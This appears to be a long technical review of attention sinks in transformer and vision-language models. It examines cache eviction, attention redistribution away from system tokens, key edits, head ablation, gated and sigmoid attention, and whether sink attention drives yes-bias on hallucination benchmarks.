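The oldest evidence comes from text-only models. To generate the next token, a model needs the keys and values of the earlier tokens, which it stores in a cache. A long text fills the cache, and the obvious way to save space is to keep only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* tested this on a text of 20,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is about 5 when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

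In experiments by researchers at MIT HAN Lab, perplexity surged when the first tokens dropped out of the cache. In one comparison it was 5.40 with those tokens and 5,158 without them. The lab describes models that had been writing coherent text and suddenly produced "complete nonsense".

Replacing the four original tokens with four line breaks brought perplexity back to about the same level as restoring the originals, so the loss of their content doesn't explain the increase. Another method also discards the first tokens, but recomputes all keys and values from the recent tokens at every step. Its perplexity was only 5.43, probably because recomputing makes the oldest remaining token the first in the sequence, where it can become a new sink. In the plain cache, that token still has the key it got when another token was the sink.

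These models therefore need a sink, but almost any token can serve as one if it is present when the model computes the keys. The collapse would also be expected if losing the sink amplifies heads that had been nearly idle, because a model trained with a sink never encountered that amplification during training. In this sense, the need comes from training, and the collapse doesn't show whether a model trained differently would also need a sink.

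### Redistributing attention at different depths

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the effect of taking attention from the system tokens depends on the layer. Chan and colleagues divided the model's 32 layers into quarters and, in one quarter at a time, moved all the attention from one group of tokens to the others. They used six benchmarks of paired yes/no questions. They also moved smaller amounts of attention in all the layers at once.

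| Layers edited | Attention moved from the source group | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 or 9–16 | all of it | lower on every benchmark |
| 17–24 | all of it | no consistent gain |
| 1–32 | 10, 20 or 30% | mostly lower, with a few marginal gains |
| 1–32 | more than 30% | the model tends to collapse |

Only the last eight layers gave substantial gains, and a later section examines those.

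In the first 16 layers, accuracy fell whichever group of tokens lost its attention, so the drop doesn't prove that the model needs its system tokens there. The reasons for the fall probably differ, though. Removing attention from the image hides the picture, and removing it from the question hides what the user asked. Removing it from the system tokens hides almost nothing but greatly increases the weight on everything else. If the system tokens receive 80 to 85% of the attention, the image and question end up with five to seven times their usual weight in layer after layer.

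Even the smaller edits amplify the remaining attention somewhat in each of the 32 layers, and this can add up.

Zero-ablation avoids this amplification, so it would show whether the model needs what the system tokens pass on in layers 1 to 16, but Chan and colleagues report it only for the last quarter of the layers. They say that Liang and Cai (2026) zero-ablate the attention to sinks among the system tokens to study what these sinks do, but largely leave aside whether they cause hallucination. The title of that study, *Not Errors but Guardians*, suggests that Liang and Cai see the sinks as protective. Zero-ablation would miss any protection that comes from keeping attention away from other tokens, since it leaves the weights on those tokens small.

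### Keeping the attention but discarding the content

The best test of whether a model needs the attention or is just damaged by its removal concerns image tokens. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) blocked the text tokens' attention to all 576 image tokens in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, fell from 61.95% to 57.41%. On its own, this drop would suggest that text tokens receive information from the image in those layers.

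They then added up the attention to the image and gave the total to one image token, instead of blocking it. Accuracy returned to 61.98%, even though the text could now attend to only a single patch of the picture. The choice of patch hardly mattered, with accuracy between 61.55% and 61.98% for the four they tried.

In those layers, the text tokens evidently depended on having something other than text to attend to, not on the picture itself. Partial masking supports this, since no particular part of the image was necessary as long as some of it remained. Across four benchmarks and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, the average score was 72.6 with nothing hidden. Hiding the first half of the image tokens in the shallow layers left it at 72.6, and hiding the second half gave 72.4. Even hiding the 90% that received the least attention lowered it only to 71.5.

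In the middle layers, the same comparison gave the opposite result. Blocking attention to the image there cut GQA accuracy to 51.73%, and giving all of that attention to one patch instead cut it to 49.42%. The model was using the image's content in these layers, so having a place to put the attention did not make up for losing that content. The two results together make the method convincing, because they show that it can detect a need for information as well as a need for a sink.

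Most of the early effect comes from the first layer. Blocking the image in layer 1 lowered the average score from 72.6 to 65.2, while blocking it in layers 2 to 7 lowered it only to 72.1. In layers 2 to 7, the system tokens could take over as sinks. Fan, Zhao and colleagues suggest that they can't do so in layer 1 because the values of text and image tokens are still very different there. It may also matter that LLaVA-1.5's text sink doesn't form until the third layer, so the first layer has no text sink to absorb the surplus attention.

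No one has run exactly this test on the system tokens, but the key-copying experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes close. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a replacement sink preserved accuracy only if it had both the original's key and its value. A replacement that works throughout the network therefore seems to need a value that has little effect, whereas an ordinary image patch worked for two layers.

### Weakening the sink's key

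A sink loses its attention if its key no longer matches the queries. Yoo and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-Omni and SALMONN2+, two models that take video, audio and text, by setting the largest-magnitude entries in the sink's key to zero. In Qwen2.5-Omni, zeroing one entry removed most of the attention to the sink. The table shows accuracy in percent on AVUT and DailyOmni, two benchmarks of questions about videos.

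| Key entries set to zero | Qwen2.5-Omni, AVUT | Qwen2.5-Omni, DailyOmni | SALMONN2+, AVUT | SALMONN2+, DailyOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.79 | 54.14 | 56.73 | 51.71 |
| Largest | 61.31 | 48.62 | 51.07 | 37.76 |
| Largest 5 | 59.94 | 47.28 | 40.16 | 25.98 |
| Largest 10 | 58.87 | 45.45 | 37.82 | 25.90 |

These losses are too large to be noise. The paper reports that the unedited Qwen2.5-Omni scores 54.14% on DailyOmni in this test and 55.38% in another, so a one-point difference would mean little. With ten entries zeroed, SALMONN2+ scores 25.90% on DailyOmni, about what guessing would give if each question has four options.

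Yoo and colleagues conclude that the sink's key carries meaningful information that shapes the attention. That is true in a narrow sense. A key determines how much attention its token gets but never enters a head's output, so the "information" that the edit destroys is the key's match with the queries. The freed attention then goes to the other tokens, as it would under masking. The result is evidence that these models need to put attention on the sink, but it doesn't show that later tokens get any information from it.

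It is less clear how much of the loss comes from the missing sink. If the missing sink explained all of it, zeroing the first entry should cause most of the loss, since that removes most of the sink's attention. This roughly holds for Qwen2.5-Omni, where the first entry accounts for 4.5 of the 6.9 points lost on AVUT, but in SALMONN2+ it accounts for only 5.7 of 18.9. SALMONN2+ may spread its sink over more entries, so that the attention disappears only when several of them are zeroed, or the larger edits may do damage unrelated to the sink. Zeroing equally large entries in another token's key would help distinguish these explanations, but Yoo and colleagues report no such control.

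The strength of the edit also matters. Zhu and colleagues raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average accuracy by 4.6 points by shrinking the sink-aligned part of every key. They used a different model and a broader edit, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, they suggest that a model may put more attention on its sink than is best and still need a sink.

*Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs* (2026) finds that audio-visual models store combined audio and visual information mainly in sink tokens, and that a subset of the sinks specialises in this. Weakening the key of such a token would hide that information. The criterion Yoo and colleagues use typically identifies one dominant sink per layer, such as the first token, which can't contain anything about the video. Their results are therefore probably about an empty sink, and may not carry over to audio-visual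 models whose main sinks come later in the prompt.

### Removing whole heads

If attention to the sink means that a head is idle, removing the heads with the most sink attention shouldn't reduce accuracy. Yoo and colleagues removed heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time and measured accuracy on two parts of AVHBench. One part tests whether sounds make the model report things that aren't visible, and the other tests whether the picture makes it report sounds that aren't there. The table lists the six heads for which they give figures.

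| Layer and head | Score for attention to the sink | Change, invented sights | Change, invented sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 3 | 0.76 | +0.88 | +0.48 |
| 18, 12 | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.87 |
| 11, 6 | 0.70 | +0.62 | +0.09 |
| 14, 12 | 0.75 | −1.32 | −0.44 |
| 16, 14 | 0.88 | −2.55 | −0.13 |
| 24, 10 | 0.78 | −3.43 | −0.48 |

Yoo and colleagues report overall changes from +1.36 to −3.91. These are the sums of the two columns, so if each column is a change in that part's own accuracy, the average change is half as large (+0.68 to −1.96). The ranking of the heads is the same either way.

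The heads whose removal hurts performance have, if anything, slightly more attention on the sink (0.80 on average, against 0.71 for the others). Six heads picked for their effects can't establish a trend, and in a model with hundreds of heads, some will appear helpful or harmful by chance. The losses of 2.6 and 3.4 points are harder to attribute to chance than the gains, which are all below one point.

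This is a good argument against pruning heads by their sink attention alone. It isn't evidence that the sink attention itself does anything, although Yoo and colleagues take it as a hint that the sink's value has a further function. A head could attend mostly to the sink for most tokens and still do something essential for a few, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B.

### Removing visual sinks

Visual sinks are the only kind of sink that most models can lose without noticeable effect. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*) identified the sinks among LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens and deleted them before the prompt reached the decoder. The average benchmark score was 52.7 with all tokens present, 52.8 without the tokens that stand out in the image encoder, 52.7 without those that become sinks in the decoder, and 52.8 without either. On the hallucination benchmarks,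 deleting both kinds moved the score from 61.1 to 61.3.

Deleting tokens at the input carries little risk of creating an unnatural internal state, because the decoder processes the slightly shorter prompt normally. Fan, Tong and colleagues also tried leaving the tokens in the prompt while stopping them from becoming sinks. In this model, the second layer's feed-forward block turns these tokens' vectors towards that of the BOS token. Skipping the block for these tokens prevented the alignment, and the average score was again 52.8.

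The attention that had gone to the visual sinks moved to the text sinks in the system prompt. In one example from Fan, Zhao and colleagues, also in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the visual sinks had held 5.34% of the attention. After their removal, the text sinks gained 5.05 percentage points, about 95% of that share. This is only one example, but larger measurements in newer models show the same shift.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues removed visual sinks by editing their keys, as described earlier. The table shows the results on V\* for the four models that have strong visual sinks and can reach their text sink in every layer.

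| Model | Text sink's share of attention | Accuracy | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.57 → 0.67 | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.54 → 0.68 | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.44 → 0.65 | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.40 → 0.51 | 50% → 50% | 97% |

InternVL3.5-8B's loss of three points might be real, but it didn't recur on HR-Bench, a set of questions about very large photographs. The model's score went from 73% to 72% on one version of the benchmark and from 69% to 70% on the other. None of the four models changed by more than a point on either version.

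This is because visual sinks contribute very little to the head's output. Their value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the typical image token's and point in much the same direction as the text sink's. At the layer where visual sinks are strongest, they hold 29 to 77% of the attention within the image, but their contribution is only 3 to 16% as long as the head's output. Moving attention from them to the text sink therefore replaces one small vector with another similar one.

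Zhang and colleagues also discarded image tokens, keeping only the most-attended quarter from one layer onward. When they ranked the tokens after the key edit, the discarded tokens included all the visual sinks, and Qwen3-VL-8B gave exactly the same answers on V\*.

This result can't be extended to the text sink. Visual sinks are idle in these models when the text sink can absorb their attention, and the text sink contributes far more, at 38 to 66% of the length of the output in the same four models. These experiments increased the models' reliance on the text sink, so they can't show that it is dispensable.

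In the smallest models, an edit can do harm even when there is hardly anything to remove. Qwen3-VL-2B has only weak visual sinks, yet the key edit lowered its accuracy on HR-Bench by 13 to 14 points. Zhang and colleagues traced the harm to the second layer, where the edit selected tokens whose keys had only a small component along the sink's direction and moved that component to the median of the image keys. This concentrated attention in a new place, at nearly 1,000 times the share it would get if attention were spread evenly. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited raised the proportion of unchanged answers on V\* from 81% to 98%. Without that check, the drop in accuracy would have seemed to show that the model needs its visual sinks.

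Google's Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers can't attend to the text sink, so certain image tokens act as sinks instead, and these tokens have value vectors of ordinary size. The same edit to the keys changed 15% of Gemma-4-12B's answers on V\*, even though it removed little of the attention to those tokens.

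## What happens when a model cannot reach its first tokens, or is built without sinks?

When a model cannot attend to its first tokens, other tokens become attention sinks. When a model is trained with another way to reduce its heads' output, the sink largely disappears and the model performs at least as well. Both results suggest that a model needs some way to handle spare attention, but doesn't specifically need the first tokens for this. But most of the evidence on sink-free designs comes from text-only models, and nobody appears to have tested whether such a design makes a vision-language model hallucinate less.

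### A window that stops short of the text sink

Most layers in Google's Gemma-4 models use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. This saves computation on long prompts. But at the standard setting, a V\* photograph takes up about 1,080 tokens, so in these layers the question cannot attend to the text sink before the image. Only seven or eight layers in each model have full attention.

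Zhang, Martin and colleagues compared sliding-window layers with full-attention layers. In the sliding-window layer where visual sinks are strongest, an average of 2.6 to 4.4 image tokens receive 63 to 81% of the attention within the image. In the full-attention layers, no image token receives a large share. Both kinds of layer process the same picture in the same model, so the image encoder alone can't explain the difference.

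They then reduced the image to 261 tokens so that the whole prompt fit inside the window. The table shows how the question's attention was divided in the sliding-window layers before and after the change, averaged over 100 photographs.

| Model | Text before the image | Image | Strongest image token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.00 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.07 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.16 | 0.16 → 0.03 |
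| Gemma-4-12B | 0.00 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.03 |

The text before the image gained about as much attention as the image lost (0.38 against 0.36 in the smallest model), and the share of the text after the image hardly changed. Surprisingly, little of this attention went to the token that serves as the text sink in the full-attention layers. It spread over the text before the image. These layers evidently need some tokens to absorb attention, but not the text sink in particular.

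Zhang and colleagues point out a weakness in the test. A smaller image is also coarser, so the model lost visual detail at the same time as it gained access to the text. A cleaner test would keep the small image and block the question's attention to the text before it. If the image sinks came back, the lost access to the text would be the cause.

The results also show that an image's attention share can be misleading. At the standard setting, the image gets 51 to 60% of the question's attention in these layers of Gemma-4, compared with about 5% in most of LLaVA-1.5. But a single image token can account for a fifth of the question's attention, so the larger share doesn't mean that Gemma-4 uses ten times as much information from the image.

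### Image sinks that affect the output

Gemma-4's image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, so attention to them strongly affects the heads' output. The table compares them with the visual sinks in the four full-attention models from the previous section. The first two columns describe the layer where visual sinks are strongest. The last three give the KL divergence after Zhang and colleagues' key edit, on V\* and the two versions of HR-Bench.

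| Model | Length of sinks' contribution relative to output | Cosine between output with and without it | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.531 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Four full-attention models | 0.03–0.16 | at least 0.98 | 0.001–0.004 | 0.000–0.003 | 0.000–0.002 |

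A contribution can be longer than the whole output if the other tokens' contributions partly cancel it. In Gemma-4-E2B, removing the sinks' contribution would turn the output by nearly a right angle.

The divergences on V\* are weak evidence that Gemma-4 needs its image sinks. On HR-Bench the sinks contribute just as much as on V\*, but most of the divergences are tiny, and Zhang and colleagues could not explain the difference. The edit also fails to remove the sinks. In Gemma-4-12B on V\*, the strongest token's share of attention within the image only falls from 0.15 to 0.13. Most of the tokens that the edit selects in Gemma-4 don't meet the study's definition of a sink, so the divergences could come from changes to ordinary image tokens.

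The size of the contributions is better evidence that these sinks affect the output, but it doesn't show what they pass on. They could hold information about the picture or add nearly the same vector for every picture, like a strong bias. Comparing the sinks' values across pictures would help show which is true.

### Attention weights that can sum to less than one

Since the softmax forces each head to distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant, one remedy is to drop that requirement. Sigmoid attention without normalisation calculates each weight from that token's score alone:

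$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

Suppose all 630 tokens in a prompt have a score of −10. The softmax gives each token 1/630 of the attention, for a total of one, even though every score is low. The sigmoid gives each token a weight of about 0.00005, for a total of about 0.03, so the head produces almost no output without needing a sink. Gu and colleagues found no attention sinks in language models of up to 1 billion parameters trained with sigmoid attention. Those models are small by current standards, and all the vision-language models discussed so far use the softmax.

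A less drastic change keeps the softmax and adds a term to the denominator. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces this idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller to add the constant 1. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models replace the constant with a learned one. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the formula for head *h*, with the learned number written here as *b*:

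$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

A learned sink term works like an extra token with a score of *b* and a value of zero. If the term takes 0.70 of the weight, the image might get 0.10 and the question 0.20, so the row sums to 0.30. Zero-ablation produced the same weights in the earlier example, but a model with a learned sink term has such rows throughout training, so they are not out of distribution.

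The learned term is especially useful with sliding windows, which can exclude the text sink. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a language model that mixes sliding-window and full-attention layers, says that very small windows can seriously harm performance, especially on long texts. With a learned sink term in each head, models with this mix of layers matched or surpassed models with full attention in every layer. Their sliding-window layers didn't need access to the first tokens as long as the heads had another way to add little to the output.

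The term apparently works best when each head has its own. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues gave the model an extra learned key and value in each layer. When all the heads in a layer shared them, the sink moved back to the first token. This is probably because heads need to reduce their output at different times and by different amounts, which a shared key and value can't provide.

### A gate on each head

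Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and scales the head's output afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, calculate the gate from the current token's vector *x*:

$$\tilde{o}_i = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot o_i$$

Here *W* is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A gate of 0.05 reduces the head's output to a twentieth however the head distributes its attention, so the head doesn't need a sink to keep its output small. Alibaba, whose Qwen team led the work, has since used gated attention in Qwen3-Next.

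Qiu and colleagues compared several gates in text-only models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. They trained each model on 400 billion tokens. The table shows the first token's average share of attention, the average size of the largest activation in each layer, perplexity (lower is better) and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Gate | First token's share | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
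|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| One number per entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.1% |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.1% |
| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.2% |
| Same gate for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.0% |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.1% |

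The two gates that nearly eliminated the sink both vary between heads, respond to the current token, and can close almost completely. When any one of these properties was missing, about 30% or more of the attention stayed on the first token. This is strong evidence that the sink mainly serves to switch individual heads off for particular tokens. The gate on the values reduced the massive activations to about an eighth of their original size but left a substantial sink, so the two don't always shrink together.

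The first token's 4.8% share of attention is far lower than before, but it is still over 20 times what the token would get if attention were spread evenly. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the length used in training, an even spread would give the first token about 0.2% on average.

The last row suggests that much of the improvement did not come from removing the sink. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 left the sink almost untouched and still produced nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the non-linear step that the gate adds between two matrices. Extra parameters can't explain the improvement, because the gate with one number per head adds only 1.6 million, while adding 201 million parameters in extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

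Sinks did the clearest harm when Qiu and colleagues extended the model's maximum text length beyond the length used in training. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the models with and without a gate scored almost the same at that length on RULER, a test of long texts (79.8 and 79.5), so the sink did little harm there. Qiu and colleagues then changed the position encoding to allow 128,000 tokens without further training, and at that length the model with the gate scored 58.8 and the one without it scored 31.7. They suggest that the attention sink may not adapt to the new encoding.

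### Attention that remains on the first token

Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in models with either the learned sink term or a gate. But some attention to the first token remains in GPT-OSS, which has the learned term. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) made a small change to the model's internal vectors. On all 30 new prompts, this increased attention to the first token in a later full-attention layer more than random changes of the same size did. The result doesn't show that this attention is large enough to count as a sink.

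### Do vision-language models benefit?

The closest measurement on images and text comes from Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Let ViT Speak*. They trained a single network to describe images, with the image tokens placed before the text. Without gates, most of the attention went to the first token. Adding a gate to each head greatly reduced this, for both image and text tokens, and increased the text's attention to the image in the deeper layers. The gates also made training more stable.

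However, the first token in this network is a patch of the image, not a system token. The image tokens can attend to each other in both directions, so the first one can collect information about the whole picture, which a BOS token in front of the image could never do. Fang and colleagues think the ungated network learned to compress the image into a few such tokens. After training, they use the network as an image encoder and attach it to an ordinary language model. In one comparison on POPE, this combination scored 89.2, against 88.4 to 88.8 for four other encoders. The encoders differ in much more than the gate, and the language model is the same throughout, so the comparison is not evidence about a gated decoder.

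*Just MLPs* (2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid vision-language model in which many layers replace softmax attention with a recurrent state, a running summary that each token updates. Blocking image information had very different effects in different layers. A recurrent layer has no softmax weights that sum to one, so a system token has no attention share there in the usual sense. The token can still influence the answer through the state, and measuring only the full-attention layers would miss that influence.

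No published study seems to have measured attention to the first token separately from attention to the rest of the system message in a vision-language model whose decoder has gates or a learned sink term. None seems to have compared hallucination in such a model with hallucination in an otherwise identical model without these features. Su and colleagues say the field still needs standard benchmarks for methods that reduce sinks. Comparing released models won't isolate the effect of gates or a sink term, because a newer Qwen model also differs from an older one in its training data and many other ways.

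A useful experiment would give the same image training to language models that differ only in their gates, then compare how often they say yes when asked about absent objects. It should include a gate limited to between 0.5 and 1, because that gate improved the text-only model while leaving its sink in place. If both gated models hallucinated equally little, the improvement would have nothing to do with the sink.

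## Does attention to system tokens make models answer "yes" too often?

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving late-layer attention from the system tokens to the image and the question makes the model answer "yes" much less often, which raises accuracy on most tests of yes-bias. The edit mostly changes how much evidence the model needs before it answers "yes", and doesn't consistently make it better at distinguishing true statements from false ones. It also does little for accuracy in a larger LLaVA model or in Qwen2-VL.

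### The system-mediated hypothesis

Most methods for reducing hallucination try to increase attention to the image. In January 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed that system tokens receive more attention than the model needs, which leaves too little for both the image and the question. They call this the system-mediated hypothesis and contrast it with the image-centric hypothesis, in which only the image receives too little attention.

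The two hypotheses make different predictions. If only the image gets too little attention, shifting attention to it from the system tokens should work as well as shifting it from the question. If the question also gets too little, the system tokens should be the better source, and shifting attention from them to the question alone should also help. Removing attention from the system tokens without shifting it elsewhere should do little, because the shortage would remain.

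Chan and colleagues tested these predictions in layers 25 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, because redistribution in earlier layers mostly did harm. They used six benchmarks made of pairs of nearly identical prompts, where the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. BEAF shows a photograph before and after an object was digitally removed. NaturalBench asks the same question about two similar photographs. SugarCrepe changes a detail in a caption, turning striped zebras into "striped-and-spotted" ones, and Winoground changes only the order of the words. HallusionBench covers optical illusions, charts and reasoning, and many MME questions ask the model to recognise an artwork, a landmark or a type of scene.

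They measured accuracy, the yes-rate, and paired accuracy, which is the share of pairs with both answers right. A model that answers "yes" to every question gets half of the paired questions right but has a paired accuracy of zero.

### Results in the last eight layers

The table shows the effect of proportional redistribution, which here moved all the system tokens' attention in these layers to the image and the question. All figures are percentages.

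| Benchmark | Questions where "yes" is right | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42.17 | 89.80 → 59.62 | 45.64 → 53.31 | 9.77 → 19.07 |
| Winoground | 50.00 | 95.38 → 75.38 | 53.38 → 57.88 | 7.38 → 19.50 |
| NaturalBench | 50.00 | 85.67 → 66.67 | 60.22 → 66.02 | 21.55 → 34.59 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.00 | 92.03 → 85.71 | 57.53 → 62.75 | 15.16 → 25.93 |
| BEAF | 34.11 | 44.69 → 32.62 | 83.74 → 88.40 | 78.62 → 84.74 |
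| MME | 50.00 | 42.29 → 28.98 | 78.98 → 72.83 | – |

(The table leaves out paired accuracy for MME. Chan and colleagues report 30.77% before the edit, but a model that answers 79% of paired questions correctly must get at least 58% of the pairs entirely right, so their figure can't cover the whole benchmark.)

The yes-rate fell on all six benchmarks, and accuracy rose on five. Three other edits had much less effect: a published method that increases attention to the image, an improvised one that doubles image attention in selected heads, and another published method that removes attention to text in selected heads. None of them brought HallusionBench's yes-rate below 88%.

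Zero-ablation of the same system attention had almost no effect. It lowered the yes-rate by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points on each benchmark and raised Winoground's paired accuracy only from 7.38% to 8.13%. The system tokens' values evidently don't push answers much towards "yes" in these layers, because deleting their contribution would have lowered the yes-rate a lot if they did. Any large effect of the system attention must come from how it limits the other tokens' weights.

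That fits the two-part hypothesis, as Chan and colleagues point out. But it also fits the scaling explanation from the section on testing, in which redistribution works by making nearly idle heads several times stronger.

They then moved all the system attention to either the image or the question. On HallusionBench, moving it to the question raised accuracy to 58.04%, and moving it to the image raised it to 51.52%. Moving attention from the question to the image gave only 47.21%. Moving system attention to the question also worked better than moving it to the image on NaturalBench (67.50% against 65.59%), SugarCrepe (64.95% against 62.47%) and Winoground (58.44% against 57.19%), and the two edits tied on BEAF. The best edit on four of these five benchmarks therefore gives the image no extra attention, which seriously undermines the idea that only the image lacks attention.

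The HallusionBench result is weaker evidence of understanding. The right answer is "no" for 57.83% of its questions, so a model that always answered "no" would get that score. The best edit answered two more of the 951 questions correctly than that.

### Coarse and fine-grained questions

MME is the exception that Chan and colleagues try hardest to explain. They suggest that attention to the system tokens encourages the model to rely on a coarse impression of the image and text. That is often enough to recognise a landmark or a stable, but not to notice that a caption has swapped two words, in which case the model defaults to "yes". If so, redistributing that attention would make finer detail available, which would explain why it helps on the five benchmarks that depend on detail and hurts on MME, which doesn't.

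They tested this on POPE. An overall impression of a scene is most misleading in the adversarial split, which asks about absent objects that usually occur with those in the picture. As they expected, accuracy rose in that split, from 82.23% to 85.10%. It fell slightly in the popular split (87.97% to 87.80%) and more in the random split (90.40% to 88.70%).

Their more direct evidence is that the cosine similarity between image and text vectors in the edited layers fell by about a third on all seven benchmarks. For example, it fell from 0.137 to 0.090 on Winoground and from 0.136 to 0.090 on MME. They take this as a sign that the model was combining images and text less.

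However, a lower similarity between image and text tokens doesn't show that either contains finer detail. A sink that adds a similar vector to every token, as Yoo and colleagues propose, would make tokens more alike, so removing it would lower the similarity even if the model learned nothing more about the picture. Chan and colleagues' very small p-values rule out chance but not this explanation.

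The account also fits poorly with one of its sources. Chan and colleagues cite Barbero and colleagues for the claim that sinks encourage the model to combine information across image and text. But Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit how much information mixes, so removing one should, if anything, increase mixing.

### Other models and other answers

LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor with better training data and higher image resolution, responded similarly on most benchmarks. Its yes-rate on HallusionBench fell from 87.17% to 61.51%, and its paired accuracy on Winoground rose from 12.63% to 21.50%. On MME, however, its accuracy fell from 75.70% to 40.61%.

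A model that always answered "no" would score 50% on MME, so a stronger lean towards "no" can't explain this collapse. Most likely, many of the outputs were neither "yes" nor "no". If the valid answers were no worse than guesses, nearly a fifth of the outputs must have been invalid. In that case, the edit damaged the model's ability to answer at all, which is a different problem from losing coarse information.

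The accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 rose by less than a point on HallusionBench and SugarCrepe, hardly changed on MME, and fell by about a point on NaturalBench and Winoground. Its yes-rate went up on three of the five benchmarks, including Winoground, where it was already too high and rose from 74.38% to 79.31%.

In this model, giving all the attention to either the image or the question worked much better than splitting it between them. On HallusionBench, accuracy rose from 50.89% to 61.30% when the image received it all and to 60.99% when the question did, but only to 51.31% when they shared it. On SugarCrepe, the gains were about six points for either one alone and less than one point for both. If the image and the question were both short of attention, we would expect sharing it to help about as much, so the hypothesis doesn't explain why sharing helps so little.

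In Qwen2-VL-7B, redistribution changed accuracy by less than 0.5% on every benchmark. Chan and colleagues still count this as support, because moving attention from the question to the image did more harm, lowering accuracy on SugarCrepe from 77.09% to 72.69%. That suggests the model needs its attention to the question. But since accuracy barely changed when the model lost system attention, that attention had little effect on accuracy, harmful or otherwise. The model may also have had bias left to correct. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) reports that a method for correcting answer bias raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 54.8% to 72.2% on VAW-Pairs, another benchmark of paired questions.

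The effect is also mostly limited to yes/no answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose by 5.8 points on NaturalBench's yes/no questions but only 0.4 points on its A/B questions. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that system attention specifically causes yes-bias. But the A/B questions also require the model to tell similar photographs apart, so accuracy on them should have improved too if redistribution gave the model better access to detail.

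One of their examples is consistent with this. They showed the model a pizza topped with strawberries and asked whether the scene was normal. The unedited model said yes and the edited model said no, though both went on to explain that strawberries are not a typical topping.

### Has the model improved, or only its threshold?

Another possible explanation for these results is that redistribution makes the model less likely to answer "yes" without changing how well it identifies what is in the image. If a model answers "yes" far too often, any shift towards "no" can raise its accuracy.

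Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found the opposite case, in which accuracy rose when a model said "yes" more often. They studied contrastive decoding, which compares the model's output with its output for a distorted input and is supposed to filter out hallucinations. On POPE's random split, LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to only 39.2% of the questions. One contrastive method raised the yes-rate to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%, but changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close raised accuracy to 89.6%. The apparent improvement from the contrastive method also depended on the model's initial bias. On a set of questions where the model already said "yes" too often, the method lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

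The same rule fits Chan and colleagues' results well. MME is the only one of their six benchmarks where the unedited model answered "yes" too rarely, and the only one where a push towards "no" reduced accuracy. But Yin and colleagues found that pushes towards "yes" also lowered MME scores, so a push in either direction may simply lower them.

It also means that the starting point matters. Yin and colleagues measured a yes-rate of 42.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial split, where Chan and colleagues measured 57.9%. A push towards "no" that helps in one set-up could do harm in the other. (Nor is a yes-bias universal among language models. In *RBCorr* (2026), the models leaned moderately towards "no" on yes/no questions.)

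Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two possibilities. It treats each prompt as giving the model some amount of evidence for "yes", and the model says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate *H* is the share of true statements that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of false statements that get one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formula for sensitivity:

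$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d*′ of zero means the model can't distinguish true statements from false ones. A *d*′ of 1 gives 69% accuracy with the best threshold and equal numbers of true and false statements. Moving the threshold raises or lowers *H* and *F* together but doesn't change *d*′.

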